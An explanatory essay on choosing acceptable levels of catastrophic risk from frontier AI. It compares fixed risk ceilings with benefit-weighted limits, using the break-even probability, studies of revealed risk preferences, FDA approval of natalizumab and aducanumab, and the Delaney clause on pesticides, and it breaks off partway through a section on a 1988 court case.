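# Benefit-weighted and fixed limits on catastrophic risk from AI

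## Two rules for deciding how much risk is acceptable

Acceptable risk is the amount of danger that a society, regulator or company will tolerate from an activity before requiring that it stop or become safer. Aviation and nuclear power regulators have written limits on risk since at least the 1980s. Since 2023, several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have also published limits on catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is the probability and severity of very large harm, from mass deaths to human extinction. The two basic kinds of limit are a fixed ceiling, which stays the same regardless of the activity's expected benefit, and a benefit-weighted limit, which rises with that benefit.

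Suppose a company has trained a powerful model and must decide whether to release it. Its staff estimate a 2% chance that releasing it would lead to a catastrophe, mostly because terrorists might use it to help make a biological weapon. If there is no catastrophe, they expect the model to speed up medical research and make a great many people better off.

Under a fixed ceiling of, say, 0.1%, the company must either add safeguards until the estimate drops below 0.1% or hold the model back, however valuable the medical research is. Under a benefit-weighted limit, the staff have to put a value on both the research and the catastrophe, then decide whether the research is worth a 2% chance of the catastrophe. If somebody then finds that the model could also help cure a common cancer, the case for release gets stronger under the benefit-weighted limit but doesn't change under the fixed ceiling.

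### Risk, thresholds and capabilities

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) define risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. Some recent risk-management standards also count good outcomes as part of risk, but the three researchers consider those only when someone has to choose how much risk to accept. A risk threshold is a stated limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be before an activity must stop or be made safer. For example, a well-known threshold in American aviation rules is that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

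A numerical risk limit means little unless we know which risks and what period it covers. The US aerospace industry used to apply three separate limits to a rocket launch, each of 30 in a million, for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. It later switched to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is about as strict as the old limits combined (90 in a million). Similarly, for a company that releases ten models a year, a 0.1% ceiling on the risk of catastrophe per release is far more permissive than a 0.1% ceiling per year.

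Nobody can yet estimate these probabilities well for AI, because there are few past incidents and researchers poorly understand why the systems fail. So developers have mostly used capability thresholds, which are defined by what a model can do, as a proxy for risk. For instance, a developer might require specified safeguards before releasing a model that can give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. Testing for this ability is far easier than estimating the resulting deaths. But the risk also depends on how many people want such a weapon, whether they can access the model, and how well prepared everyone else is.

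Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies first decide how much risk they would accept, use that to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when they make decisions. They don't want the risk threshold to dictate the result while risk estimates are so poor. Under this approach, benefits can affect where the capability thresholds end up. If a company finds that one of them allows more risk than it meant to accept, Koessler and colleagues say it may still keep that threshold because the capabilities in question are so useful.

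A limit can apply to absolute risk, which is the whole risk a system poses, or to marginal risk, which is what the system adds to the risk that would exist without it. Where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer a limit on marginal risk. They express it as an absolute increase rather than a percentage, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from sharks. But marginal risk depends on the baseline, and if a company includes its competitors' future models in that baseline, its own contribution looks small. Its competitors can reason the same way, and then each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

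### The break-even probability

The simplest benefit-weighted limit comes out of a short calculation. Let *p* be the probability that going ahead causes a catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, the activity brings a benefit *B*. If there is one, it causes a loss *L*. Both are differences from what would happen if the company did not proceed, and both are in the same units. The expected benefit is (1 − *p*)*B* and the expected loss is *pL*, so going ahead pays on average when

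(1 − *p*)*B* > *pL*.

Moving the terms in *p* to one side gives *B* > *p*(*B* + *L*), and so the limit on *p* is

*p\** = *B* / (*B* + *L*).

This is the break-even probability, the chance of catastrophe at which expected loss equals expected benefit. If *L* is 100 and success is worth 1, the break-even probability is about 1%, so the company with the 2% estimate should not release. If success is worth 10 instead, the break-even probability is about 9%, and the same company should release. If success is worth 100, equal to the loss from a catastrophe, the break-even probability is 50%.

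The break-even probability depends only on the ratio of *B* to *L*. When *B* is much smaller than *L*, the probability is close to *B*/*L*, so doubling the benefit roughly doubles the risk the rule allows. As *B* grows, the probability rises more slowly and approaches 100% without reaching it, so the rule sets no fixed limit below 100%.

The calculation assumes that a release has only two possible outcomes, when a real one has many, and that deaths, cures and money can be measured on one scale. It also treats a certain loss of 1 as equal to a 1% chance of losing 100, which many people would reject when the larger loss is a catastrophe. Someone who wants more caution can require the expected benefit to be several times the expected loss. In its 2018 AI principles, Google similarly said that where there was a material risk of harm, it would proceed only if it believed the benefits "substantially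 outweigh" the risks. If "substantially" means tenfold, the limit becomes *B*/(*B* + 10*L*), and a benefit of 10 against a loss of 100 justifies a risk of about 1% instead of 9%. This limit is much stricter, but it is still benefit-weighted because it rises whenever *B* does.

Capped weighing is a mixed rule. Benefits may justify risk, but only below a fixed ceiling *c*:

*p* ≤ min(*c*, *p\**).

With *L* at 100 and a ceiling of 0.1%, the three rules allow the following.

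| Value of success (*B*) | Benefit-weighted limit (*p\**) | Fixed ceiling | Capped weighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 1 | about 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | about 9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

In the top row, a fixed ceiling on its own would let a company run a 0.08% risk of catastrophe for almost no benefit, whereas capped weighing would forbid it.

Many industries already combine two thresholds in a similar way. Above the upper one, the risk is unacceptable. Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which usually means until further safety measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Below the lower threshold, the operator need do nothing more. The scheme grew out of a 1974 British workplace safety law, and nuclear regulators use it, among others. In the middle zone, operators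 weigh the cost of extra safety, not the activity's benefits. Koessler and colleagues point out that a regulator could in principle apply a different test there. A test of benefits would turn the scheme into capped weighing.

### Benefits inside a fixed ceiling

The two rules are closer than they look, because somebody has to choose the ceiling, and it is hard to see how anyone could choose it without some idea of what the activity is for. Guidance on risk often rules out counting benefits once a risk is above the unacceptable level. Koessler and colleagues read this as advice about using a threshold. They argue that benefits should always count when someone defines the threshold, and that greater benefits can justify a less strict one.

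Suppose a regulator believes that AI models of a certain kind are worth 1 against a possible loss of 100. Using the formula, the regulator sets a ceiling of 1% and forbids companies to argue about benefits case by case. Ten years later, everyone agrees that such models are worth 10. The formula would now allow a risk of about 9%, but a company whose model carries a 2% risk still can't go ahead, because the fixed ceiling depends on the regulator's old judgment about benefits. *The realities of risk-cost-benefit analysis* (2015), a review article in *Science*, similarly argues that analysts make ethical judgments when they set the terms of a formal analysis, before they make any scientific judgments about the evidence.

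In practice, the rules differ in who may reconsider the benefits, and when. A benefit-weighted limit lets the person deciding on a particular release do so, while a fixed ceiling leaves it to the body that wrote the ceiling, which decides for all cases at once. If that body raised the ceiling every time forecasts of benefit improved, the ceiling would become a benefit-weighted limit with a delay.

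Existing ceilings seem to reflect quite different judgments. Regulators in many fields limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year, but they agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ran from one in a million per year down to one in a hundred billion, depending on the industry and the country. The loose limit was for transporting dangerous substances in Britain and the strict one was for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland, so some of this 100,000-fold gap may come from differences in what the limits cover.

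Most regulators appear to have copied their numbers from other industries, but a few have tried to calculate them. Maritime regulators used aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, to work out how much benefit should justify one expected death, and they measured benefit by company revenue. Revenue would be an awkward measure for AI, since a scientific discovery can be worth far more to the world than to the company whose model made it. The remaining method is to infer what risks people would accept elsewhere from the risks they already accept.

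### Does society accept more risk for more benefit?

The engineer Chauncey Starr made the best-known attempt at such an inference in 1969. He assumed that national accident records show consistent patterns in the deaths people tolerate from technology, and that these patterns last long enough to be useful for prediction. According to Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, his approach also assumed that society has found a nearly optimal balance of risk and benefit by trial and error. Starr concluded that the acceptability of risk was "crudely proportional to the third power of the benefits (real or imagined)", so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. This relationship is much steeper than the break-even formula, though it describes the risk people do accept rather than the risk they should accept.

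Starr based the cube on two sets of data. In the first, he found that miners' accident rates rose with roughly the third power of their wages. He then estimated the risks and benefits of several voluntary and involuntary activities, and saw a similar pattern. For the same benefit, the voluntary activities were about a thousand times riskier, so he also claimed that people will accept about a thousand times more risk from something they choose, such as skiing, than from something imposed on them.

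Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalyzed the same data and could not reproduce the cubic relation. They pointed out that only part of a miner's wage is payment for danger, because people in safe jobs earn wages too. After they subtracted $2.00 an hour as the pay for basic services in 1967, the relation between risk and the remaining pay was essentially linear. Two earlier critics, Connolly and Mazur, had added other kinds of mining and other American states to the wage data and concluded that it justified no general relationship.

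The other activities did no better. The best fit for the voluntary ones was a power of 1.8. The involuntary curve had four points, and Starr had assigned no benefit to one of them, natural hazards, so its position along the benefit axis was arbitrary. When Otway and Cohen dropped it, the other three (motor vehicles, commercial aviation and electric power) gave about a sixth power. Even those points could shift a lot depending on how benefit was estimated. Starr had valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year by estimating how much national income would be lost without it, but the combined sales of the electricity, gas and sanitary industries suggested no more than $100.

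The exponent is not much use for setting a limit, because it can be one, two or six depending on what counts as a benefit and which data points are included. Otway and Cohen thought a simple mathematical law was unlikely, though they accepted that some relationship between benefit and tolerated risk clearly exists. They also noted that Starr had properly qualified his results, but others had begun to treat them as laws.

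In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked people directly how much risk they would accept. They surveyed members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands about 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. Some participants rated the benefits to society and others rated the risk of death. For each item, everyone then said whether the present risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer it would have to be or how many times riskier it could be. The researchers scaled the perceived risk down or up by that factor to get an acceptable level of risk.

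Perceived benefit had little to do with the risks people thought they currently faced, but it correlated with the risks they called acceptable, at 0.42 and 0.31 in the two groups. People seemed to allow more risk where they saw more benefit, though even a correlation of 0.42 leaves over 80% of the variation between activities unexplained. Slovic and colleagues took the surveys of this period as support for Starr's general idea. They added that familiarity, control, fairness, knowledge and the potential for catastrophe also affect what people accept, and they left open whether some risks are unacceptable whatever their benefits.

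The result has not held up well. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. People ranked the risks and the benefits in much the same order as in 1978, but the correlations between benefit and acceptable risk were now −0.12 and −0.19, neither distinguishable from zero. The method may partly explain this. The share of judgments that an activity should be safer fell from half in 1978 to about a quarter in 2013, when two-thirds of judgments were that the present risk was fine. If most people accept the present risk, their "acceptable risk" is largely the same as the present risk, which had no connection with benefit in either study. Handguns had the highest perceived risk on the list, yet people judged that risk acceptable almost exactly as it was. It is hard to read that as a considered view that handguns do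 enough good to make up for the deaths.

### The argument for each rule

The argument for weighing benefits is that refusing a risk can also do harm. A vaccine or a new source of energy can be dangerous and still make the world safer overall, so a limit that ignores benefits will sometimes block the safer option. Sunstein (2005) gives the example of genetically modified food. Many Europeans want strict regulation because the consequences are uncertain and could include real harm, while many Americans reply that the likely benefits far outweigh the likely harms. Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, sets out the general position before disputing it, and quotes Sunstein's claim that regulation can't be evidence-based unless regulators assess both costs and benefits, in numbers as far as possible. Defenders of this position fear that sentiment and errors of reasoning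 will otherwise decide. They can also object that a single limit allows the same risk from a model that might cure cancer as from one that writes advertisements.

The argument for a fixed ceiling has a lot to do with who decides. A company that has already built a model has strong reasons to find its risk acceptable. Koessler and colleagues see a limit set in advance as a guard against this motivated reasoning, though they concede that the company may then understate the risk instead. Under a benefit-weighted limit, the company can also loosen the limit by exaggerating the benefits. The people who would suffer in a catastrophe are mostly outside the company and have not agreed to the risk. Some people also regard the protection of health as an absolute goal, and a 1990 conference report from the National Academies recorded their disbelief that an analysis built on trade-offs could ever achieve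 it. A ceiling also has a practical attraction. In *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff calls the acceptable level of risk perhaps the most widely sought quantity in the management of hazardous technologies, because anyone whose technology fell below it could get on with their business.

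## Drug approval: natalizumab and the weighing of benefit against fatal side effects

Drug approval is probably the most familiar benefit-weighted limit. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no maximum death rate that every drug must stay under. It may approve a cancer drug that kills a few of the people who take it, yet reject a far safer hay fever pill. Because all drugs can have adverse effects, the FDA considers a drug safe if its benefits outweigh its risks, as it explains in its guidance for drug companies, *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023). The company must show that they do, and must also provide substantial evidence that the drug works.

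### The FDA's framework

FDA reviewers set out their reasoning in a table with four rows: the condition the drug treats, current treatment options, benefit, and risk and risk management. In each row they enter the evidence and its uncertainties, then their conclusions. They finish with an overall judgment in words. They use no formula like the one for the break-even probability and don't have to convert pain, disability and death into a common unit.

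The first two rows strongly affect how much risk the FDA will accept, even though they don't describe the new drug. The FDA tolerates more risk when a disease is serious and existing treatments fail, and less when safer treatments are available or when healthy people will take the drug to prevent an illness. It treats uncertainty the same way. If patients with a serious disease have few options, it may approve a drug on weaker evidence, for example through accelerated approval.

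A company whose drug has a life-threatening side effect can improve its case for approval without changing the drug. It can find a group of patients for whom the benefits clearly outweigh the risks and ask for approval for that group only. It can also show that a lower dose works almost as well, or that patients can tell early whether the drug is helping and stop if it isn't.

The FDA considers patients' own wishes, but it will refuse a drug that would do more harm than good among the intended patients overall, even if some of them would accept the risk. It also counts some harm to other people. When it reviews opioid painkillers, for instance, it considers misuse and accidental exposure among people who were never prescribed them.

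### Natalizumab's trials and withdrawal

In multiple sclerosis (MS), immune cells damage the brain and spinal cord. Most patients have relapses, which are attacks of symptoms such as weakness or vision loss, and many become steadily more disabled. Natalizumab, which Biogen sells as Tysabri, keeps immune cells from crossing into the brain.

The main evidence for the drug is in *A randomized, placebo-controlled trial of natalizumab for relapsing multiple sclerosis* (2006). The researchers randomly assigned 627 patients to natalizumab and 315 to a placebo, and both groups received infusions every four weeks for more than two years. All had relapsed at least once in the previous year, and their median age was 37. The two main outcomes were the relapse rate after one year and, after two, whether a patient's disability had worsened by at least one point on a standard scale and stayed worse for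 12 weeks.

Natalizumab cut the relapse rate at one year by 68%. Over two years, 17% of patients on the drug had a lasting increase in disability, compared with 29% on placebo. The drug's label, FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, lists yearly relapse rates over the two years of 0.22 on natalizumab and 0.67 on placebo.

The FDA gave natalizumab accelerated approval in November 2004, before the two-year results were available, when about 1,100 MS patients had taken it for a year or more. According to *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*, a presentation by Jones and Katz of the FDA, nobody had seen a case of PML in patients taking the drug before it went on sale. PML is a viral brain infection that usually causes death or severe disability and has no reliable treatment.

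Finding no cases among 1,100 people was limited evidence of safety, because a trial of that size would have about a 5% chance of finding none even if the true rate were 2.7 per 1,000. The risk also turned out to rise with time on the drug, especially after two years, and most of these patients hadn't taken it long enough to reveal the problem.

Within weeks of approval, Biogen reported two cases in MS patients who had taken natalizumab with interferon beta-1a, an older MS drug, for more than two years in a trial. A third case followed in a patient with Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut. Two of the three patients died. Biogen stopped selling natalizumab in February 2005, and the FDA halted the clinical trials.

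### The return in 2006

Biogen then re-examined the patients from its trials and found no further cases. Slides published by the National Academies report a total of about three cases among 3,000 patients, the source of the estimate of 1 in 1,000. With only three cases, the true rate could easily have been anywhere from about 0.2 to 3 per 1,000. Nobody knew whether the rate would rise as patients took the drug for longer.

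An FDA advisory committee met in March 2006 to consider whether natalizumab should return to the market. According to Psychiatric Times, FDA staff had written before the meeting that "it is unclear for which patients the risk-benefit profile would be acceptable". Many patients had no doubt that the risk was acceptable. The daughter of a woman with MS told the committee that her mother had stopped using her walker after a single dose, but was now getting much worse without the drug. "We're willing to take that 1-in-1,000 risk," she said, according to the Sun Journal.

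Greg Shoukimas, a doctor for one of the patients who had died, disagreed. According to BioWorld, he said her MS diagnosis "was never clearly established", so he found her enrollment in a natalizumab trial "incomprehensible". If she didn't have MS, she took the same risk as everyone else in the trial with no prospect of benefit.

All 12 committee members voted to bring natalizumab back. They voted 7 to 5 to allow it as a first treatment, according to PharmaTimes' *Tysabri should return to market, says FDA panel*. The FDA was more cautious than the majority when it approved the drug's return in June 2006. It explained in *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* that the drug was for patients who hadn't responded well enough to other MS treatments or couldn't tolerate them. Patients also had to take it without other drugs that affect the immune system.

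The FDA allowed sales only through a restricted program called TOUCH, which it describes in the *TYSABRI Risk Minimization Action Plan*. Each patient had to sign a form showing they understood the risk. Staff at registered infusion centers completed a checklist before every dose, and doctors decided every six months whether to continue treatment. Biogen had to report each confirmed case of PML to the FDA within 15 days.

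### Why the same risk suited some patients and not others

If 1,000 patients like those in the main trial took natalizumab for two years, about 120 fewer of them would have a lasting increase in disability than if they had taken a placebo, and they would have about 900 fewer relapses in total. At the 2006 estimate, one of them would get PML. Many people would accept that exchange, but these benefits are relative to no treatment. Someone already doing well on interferon would gain only natalizumab's improvement over interferon, while taking on the same extra risk of PML.

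Dorsey, Thompson and colleagues (2007), in *Quantifying the Risks and Benefits of Natalizumab in Relapsing Multiple Sclerosis*, measured the drug's benefits and risks in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, and a year of illness counts for less. They estimated that over the first two years the average patient gained 0.033 QALYs, or about 12 days, from fewer relapses and less disability, and lost 0.001 to PML. On these figures, PML would have to be about 30 times as common to cancel the benefit.

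That margin depends heavily on the two-year period. A loss of 0.001 QALYs from a risk of 1 in 1,000 is about one QALY per infection, but a 37-year-old who dies loses far more than a year. If each infection meant a loss of 30 QALYs, the expected loss would be 0.03, almost as large as the gain. But a longer period also increases the benefit, because the drug prevents disability that could have lasted for decades. Over 20 years, one estimate of the gain compared with no treatment is 0.80 QALYs, and the loss from PML is only 0.06. Compared with interferon, the gain is 0.38, and PML would cancel it at about 7.6 cases per 1,000 patients treated for 18 months.

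Later research showed that hardly anyone's risk was 1 in 1,000. PML comes from the JC virus, which is common and usually harmless. *Risk of natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (2012), a study funded by the drug's makers, covered 212 cases among 99,571 patients, or 2.1 per 1,000. Of the patients with PML, 54 had stored blood from before their diagnosis, and all 54 had antibodies to the virus. Risk also rose with time on natalizumab and with earlier use of drugs that suppress the immune system.

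In January 2012 the FDA cleared a blood test for the antibodies and added a table of risks to the label. The table below compares the 2012 estimates with those in the 2023 label, which draws on data from about 100,000 American patients.

| Patient group | PML cases per 1,000, 2012 estimate | PML cases per 1,000, 2023 label |
|---|---|---|
| No antibodies | 0.09 or less | 0.1 |
| Antibodies, no earlier immunosuppressants, up to 2 years on natalizumab | under 1 | under 1 |
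| Same, third and fourth years | 4 | 2 |
| Antibodies and earlier immunosuppressants, up to 2 years on natalizumab | 2 | 1 |
| Same, third and fourth years | 11 | 6 |

In 2012, the risk of PML in the highest group was more than 100 times the risk in the lowest. Patients without antibodies were far below the rough break-even of 7.6 per 1,000 for people who could take interferon instead, while those with all three risk factors had no margin. The time periods don't match exactly, and some other models put the break-even above the highest group's risk. Still, a patient with all three risk factors and a workable alternative had a good reason to switch, and one without antibodies had little reason to worry about PML. FDA (2012) told doctors to consider the balance carefully for patients with antibodies and another risk factor, but it didn't forbid treatment.

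The test may have prevented infections as well as informing choices. *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy Incidence and Risk Stratification Among Natalizumab Users in France* found that PML became less common among French patients after 2013, possibly because doctors had started using the test widely.

The restrictions on natalizumab also depend on the condition it treats. By 2023 the FDA had dropped its advice that MS patients try other drugs first, but it still required this for Crohn's disease, where the drug's benefit is more modest. In one trial, 26% of Crohn's patients on natalizumab were in remission at both 8 and 12 weeks, compared with 16% on placebo. Crohn's patients who see no improvement within 12 weeks have to stop taking the drug, so that they don't remain at risk without benefiting.

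### Aducanumab and unconfirmed benefits

The FDA at first misjudged natalizumab's harm, but the drug's benefit was real. The benefit of aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, was less certain. Biogen stopped two large trials in 2019 after an early analysis predicted that they would fail. Fuller data later showed that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial showed no benefit. Brain scans showed swelling or bleeding in about 40% of high-dose patients, most of whom had no symptoms.

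In November 2020, none of the FDA's outside advisers agreed that the one favorable trial could serve as the main evidence that aducanumab worked. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021. It used accelerated approval, which lets it rely on a surrogate measure, such as a laboratory result or scan, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit patients would notice. Aducanumab clearly removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and the FDA accepted this as the surrogate. Three of the advisers resigned. Congressional investigators concluded in 2022 that the approval process had been "rife with irregularities".

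Under accelerated approval, the company has to confirm the drug's benefit in a later trial. In January 2024, Biogen announced that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the confirmatory trial, saying it was shifting resources to other Alzheimer's treatments. That trial will therefore not show whether the drug helped. The FDA never ordered the drug off the market.

Confirmatory trials for other drugs with accelerated approval are also often late or disappointing. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department counted 104 accelerated approvals with unfinished confirmatory trials, and about a third of those trials had passed their planned completion dates. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, examined 46 approved uses of cancer drugs more than five years after accelerated approval. Only 20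 had been shown to help patients live longer or better, but the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, and companies had withdrawn 10.

The drug industry has some of the strictest rules of evidence anywhere, yet regulators still credit benefits before anyone has confirmed them. Accelerated approval can work out, as it did for natalizumab, whose two-year results confirmed the early ones. But a regulator that relies on a surrogate endpoint accepts real risks in exchange for a predicted benefit, and it needs a way to reverse the decision if the prediction fails. In late 2022, Congress gave the FDA stronger powers to require that confirmatory trials start before approval and to withdraw drugs faster.

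### Would this kind of weighing work for AI?

Most of the conditions that made it possible to weigh natalizumab's risks against its benefits are missing or weaker when a frontier developer releases a model. For example, PML strikes the same person who takes the drug in the hope of walking better, but if terrorists use an AI model to make a biological weapon, most of the victims may never have used the model. They might have benefited from it indirectly, such as through new medicines, but nobody can promise that the people who benefit will be the people at risk. A regulator can count harm to outsiders, as the FDA does with opioids, but this only makes the weighing more accurate and doesn't make the trade fairer to those outsiders.

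Natalizumab patients also chose their risk. They signed a form, and anyone who disliked the odds could stay on interferon. Not everyone whom an AI catastrophe might kill could give consent, and a person who objects can't opt out. The closest substitute is for governments to decide for their citizens, but people in other countries would share the danger without a vote.

The evidence about benefits is also usually weaker for AI than for natalizumab. A hospital could run a randomized trial of an AI model that reads X-rays, much as Biogen did with natalizumab. But the benefits that might justify a risk of catastrophe, such as cures for common cancers or much faster economic growth, are much larger and further away. They are forecasts, and a model's score on a biology exam is a surrogate for them in roughly the way amyloid was for memory. Models also change quickly. Researchers needed about seven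 years to work out which natalizumab patients were in danger, and the drug stayed the same throughout, whereas few AI models remain in use that long.

Perhaps the most important difference is the size of the worst outcome. Each infusion of natalizumab puts one patient at risk, so the FDA could learn from three cases and stop sales before there were hundreds. When 100,000 people take a drug, regulators can also use the average rate to compare harm with benefit. At 2.1 cases per 1,000, about 210 of them will get PML, and regulators can weigh that loss against the benefits to the others. A catastrophe that kills most of humanity would happen once or not at all, so regulators couldn't use the first case to correct their estimate, and there might be no survivors to receive the average benefit.

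A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can withdraw it by switching it off, arguably faster than Biogen could recall natalizumab. But if the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, other people will keep their copies. Switching off a model also can't undo an attack it has already helped someone plan. Drugs have a milder version of this problem, since some patients developed PML after they stopped taking natalizumab.

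### The case for drug-style approval of AI

Some people want AI developers to go through something like the FDA's process despite these differences. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told a US Senate committee in 2023 that AI needed a safety review like the FDA's before wide release. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, made a more detailed proposal that year in *Safe before sale*. It recommended that developers have to prove their systems are safe and get approval at several stages of a model's development and use.

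The best argument from advocates of drug-style approval for AI is about who must prove what, and when, more than about weighing benefits. Without an approval system, a company can release a model unless somebody shows that it is too dangerous, and the company holds most of the evidence. Drug companies can't sell a new drug until they have handed their data to reviewers who don't profit from the sale. A similar rule for AI would have outsiders review a developer's evidence before release, so the decision wouldn't rest only on the developer's hopes for its model.

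Drug regulation also offers options between approval and refusal. Companies test drugs on small groups before larger ones, and a regulator could similarly require an AI developer to start with a few hundred vetted users. A model that is useful in biology but dangerous if misused could be released under a system like the TOUCH program. Registered laboratories could have access, with checks on how they use the model and a duty to report incidents quickly.

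Critics can reply that nobody yet knows how to test AI models well enough to approve them. Supporters can reasonably answer that an approval requirement might push companies to pay for better tests, as happened with drugs. Before 1962, American companies didn't have to prove that their drugs worked, and many of their studies were poor. Congress then required evidence from well-controlled investigations, which helped make the randomized trial standard.

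Under this approach, a review that took years would keep useful models from people who need them, and a quicker one might repeat the problems of accelerated approval. Supporters could still hold that some levels of catastrophic risk are too high for any benefit to justify. Under capped weighing, a regulator could weigh ordinary harms, such as bad medical advice, against a model's benefits, as the FDA does with drugs, but only after the company had shown that the model's catastrophic risk was below the ceiling.

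## Pesticides in food: one law with a fixed limit, another that weighed benefits

From 1958 to 1996, American law applied both a fixed limit and a benefit-weighted limit to the same pesticides. A pesticide that caused tumors in rats could be legal on fresh tomatoes because its benefits to farmers outweighed its risks, but illegal in tomato paste however small the risk. Pesticides therefore allow a more direct comparison of the two rules than drugs do.

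### The Delaney clause and FIFRA

The fixed limit was the Delaney clause, which Congress added to the food and drug law in 1958. It says that no food additive counts as safe "if it is found to induce cancer" in people or animals, whatever the dose, the size of the risk or the additive's usefulness. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), Judge Mary Schroeder traced the clause to an FDA decision to allow small amounts of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, in food. Representative James Delaney thought the decision had opened a door to carcinogens and wanted it "slammed shut and locked". Scientists had told Congress that they couldn't determine a safe dose for any carcinogen, so a complete ban looked like the only safe choice.

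The benefit-weighted limit was in the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), which requires companies to register a pesticide with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling it. FIFRA forbids "unreasonable" risks, and the EPA must consider a pesticide's economic, social and environmental costs and benefits when deciding whether its risks are reasonable. Under a separate 1954 law on residues on raw crops, regulators had to set limits that kept consumers safe, but also had to consider whether the country would have enough good food at affordable prices.

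In practice, the EPA weighed benefits less often than these laws allowed. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the agency's recent decisions in *The Current System: Theory and Practice*, a chapter of a 1987 report. The EPA rarely refused a residue on a raw crop if it estimated the lifetime risk of cancer at less than 1 in a million, and it rarely approved one with a risk above 1 in 10,000. Between those levels, it looked for ways to reduce people's exposure and sometimes considered benefits. EPA staff had more or less arrived at capped weighing, though Congress had not told them to set a cap.

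For processed food, the amount of residue determined which rule applied. If it was no higher than the legal limit for the raw crop, the weighing rule still applied. But if drying, milling or juicing concentrated the residue above that limit, it became a food additive and fell under the Delaney clause. The EPA would then also refuse to allow the pesticide on the raw crop or register it for that use. A pesticide could therefore pass FIFRA's test easily and still be illegal for a whole crop.

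### The Delaney paradox

This could turn out badly, as it did with hops. In the 1980s the chemical company Rhône-Poulenc wanted to sell American hop growers a new fungicide called fosetyl-Al. EPA guidelines called for companies to test the highest dose that animals could tolerate, and fosetyl-Al was so mildly poisonous that this dose was about 4% of the animals' diet. Kidney tumors became more common at that dose. The EPA estimated the risk to consumers at about 1 in 100 million, but it had to refuse approval because drying the hops concentrated the residue.

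Hop growers mostly used older fungicides called EBDCs. According to *Case Studies of the EPA's Application of the Delaney Clause* (Wiles, 1987), EBDC residues on hops carried an estimated cancer risk of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, at least a thousand times the risk from the new fungicide, fosetyl-Al. Even a partial switch to fosetyl-Al would probably have made beer drinkers safer.

The Delaney clause did not exempt older pesticides, but the EPA had never used it to withdraw an existing approval, usually because the agency lacked acceptable data on whether a pesticide caused cancer or became concentrated in processing. Fosetyl-Al was therefore at a disadvantage compared with older, poorly tested pesticides because its own tests had been unusually thorough.

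The National Research Council's full report, *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987), called this the Delaney paradox. It estimated the cancer risk from residues of 28 pesticides and found that about 90% of that risk came from uses that regulators had approved before 1978. It also calculated how much of the total risk each of four possible rules would remove.

| Rule for pesticides that cause tumors | Estimated cancer risk removed |
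|---|---|
| Zero limit for all food | 100% |
| Zero limit for processed food and the crops it comes from | 55% |
| Limit of 1 in a million for each pesticide on each crop, raw and processed food combined | 98% |
| Limit of 1 in a million, counting processed food only | 35% |

The second rule is a strict version of the Delaney clause, applied to old and new pesticides alike. It leaves 45% of the risk in place because the EPA classed meat, milk and many fruits and vegetables as having no processed form. The third rule removes almost all the risk while withdrawing only 32% of the approvals for these pesticides. This is possible because ten pesticides on 15 foods accounted for nearly 80% of the risk.

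The 1-in-a-million limit is also a fixed ceiling, since the committee calculated its effect without allowing for benefits. A zero limit for all food would remove slightly more risk, but the committee thought it would severely disrupt farming in some regions, particularly where growers relied on fungicides. The committee saw merit in the 1-in-a-million limit if the EPA applied it to every pesticide and every kind of food.

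These figures are rough because the committee assumed that food contained the maximum legal residue, which it rarely does. For captan, another fungicide, the EPA's risk estimate fell about a thousandfold when the agency used residues measured in food from shops. The committee therefore trusted the comparison between rules more than any single number.

The calculations also left out how farmers would respond. Because growers can switch products, limiting the risk from each one doesn't guarantee a limit on the total. *Comparing the Impact of the Scenarios*, another chapter of the report, warns that banning the riskiest apple fungicides could raise the total risk if growers switched to more potent ones that had previously seen little use. For potatoes, a limit of 1 in a million would initially remove one fungicide. Growers would then use more of the others, whose risks would eventually exceed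 the limit too.

### A court refuses to make an exception

In 1988 the EPA tried to solve the problem by reinterpreting the Delaney clause. It announced that it would allow residues in processed food if the cancer risk was trivial, and so it kept its approvals for four pesticides it had recently found to cause cancer. They included benomyl, used on grapes and tomatoes, and mancozeb, an EBDC.

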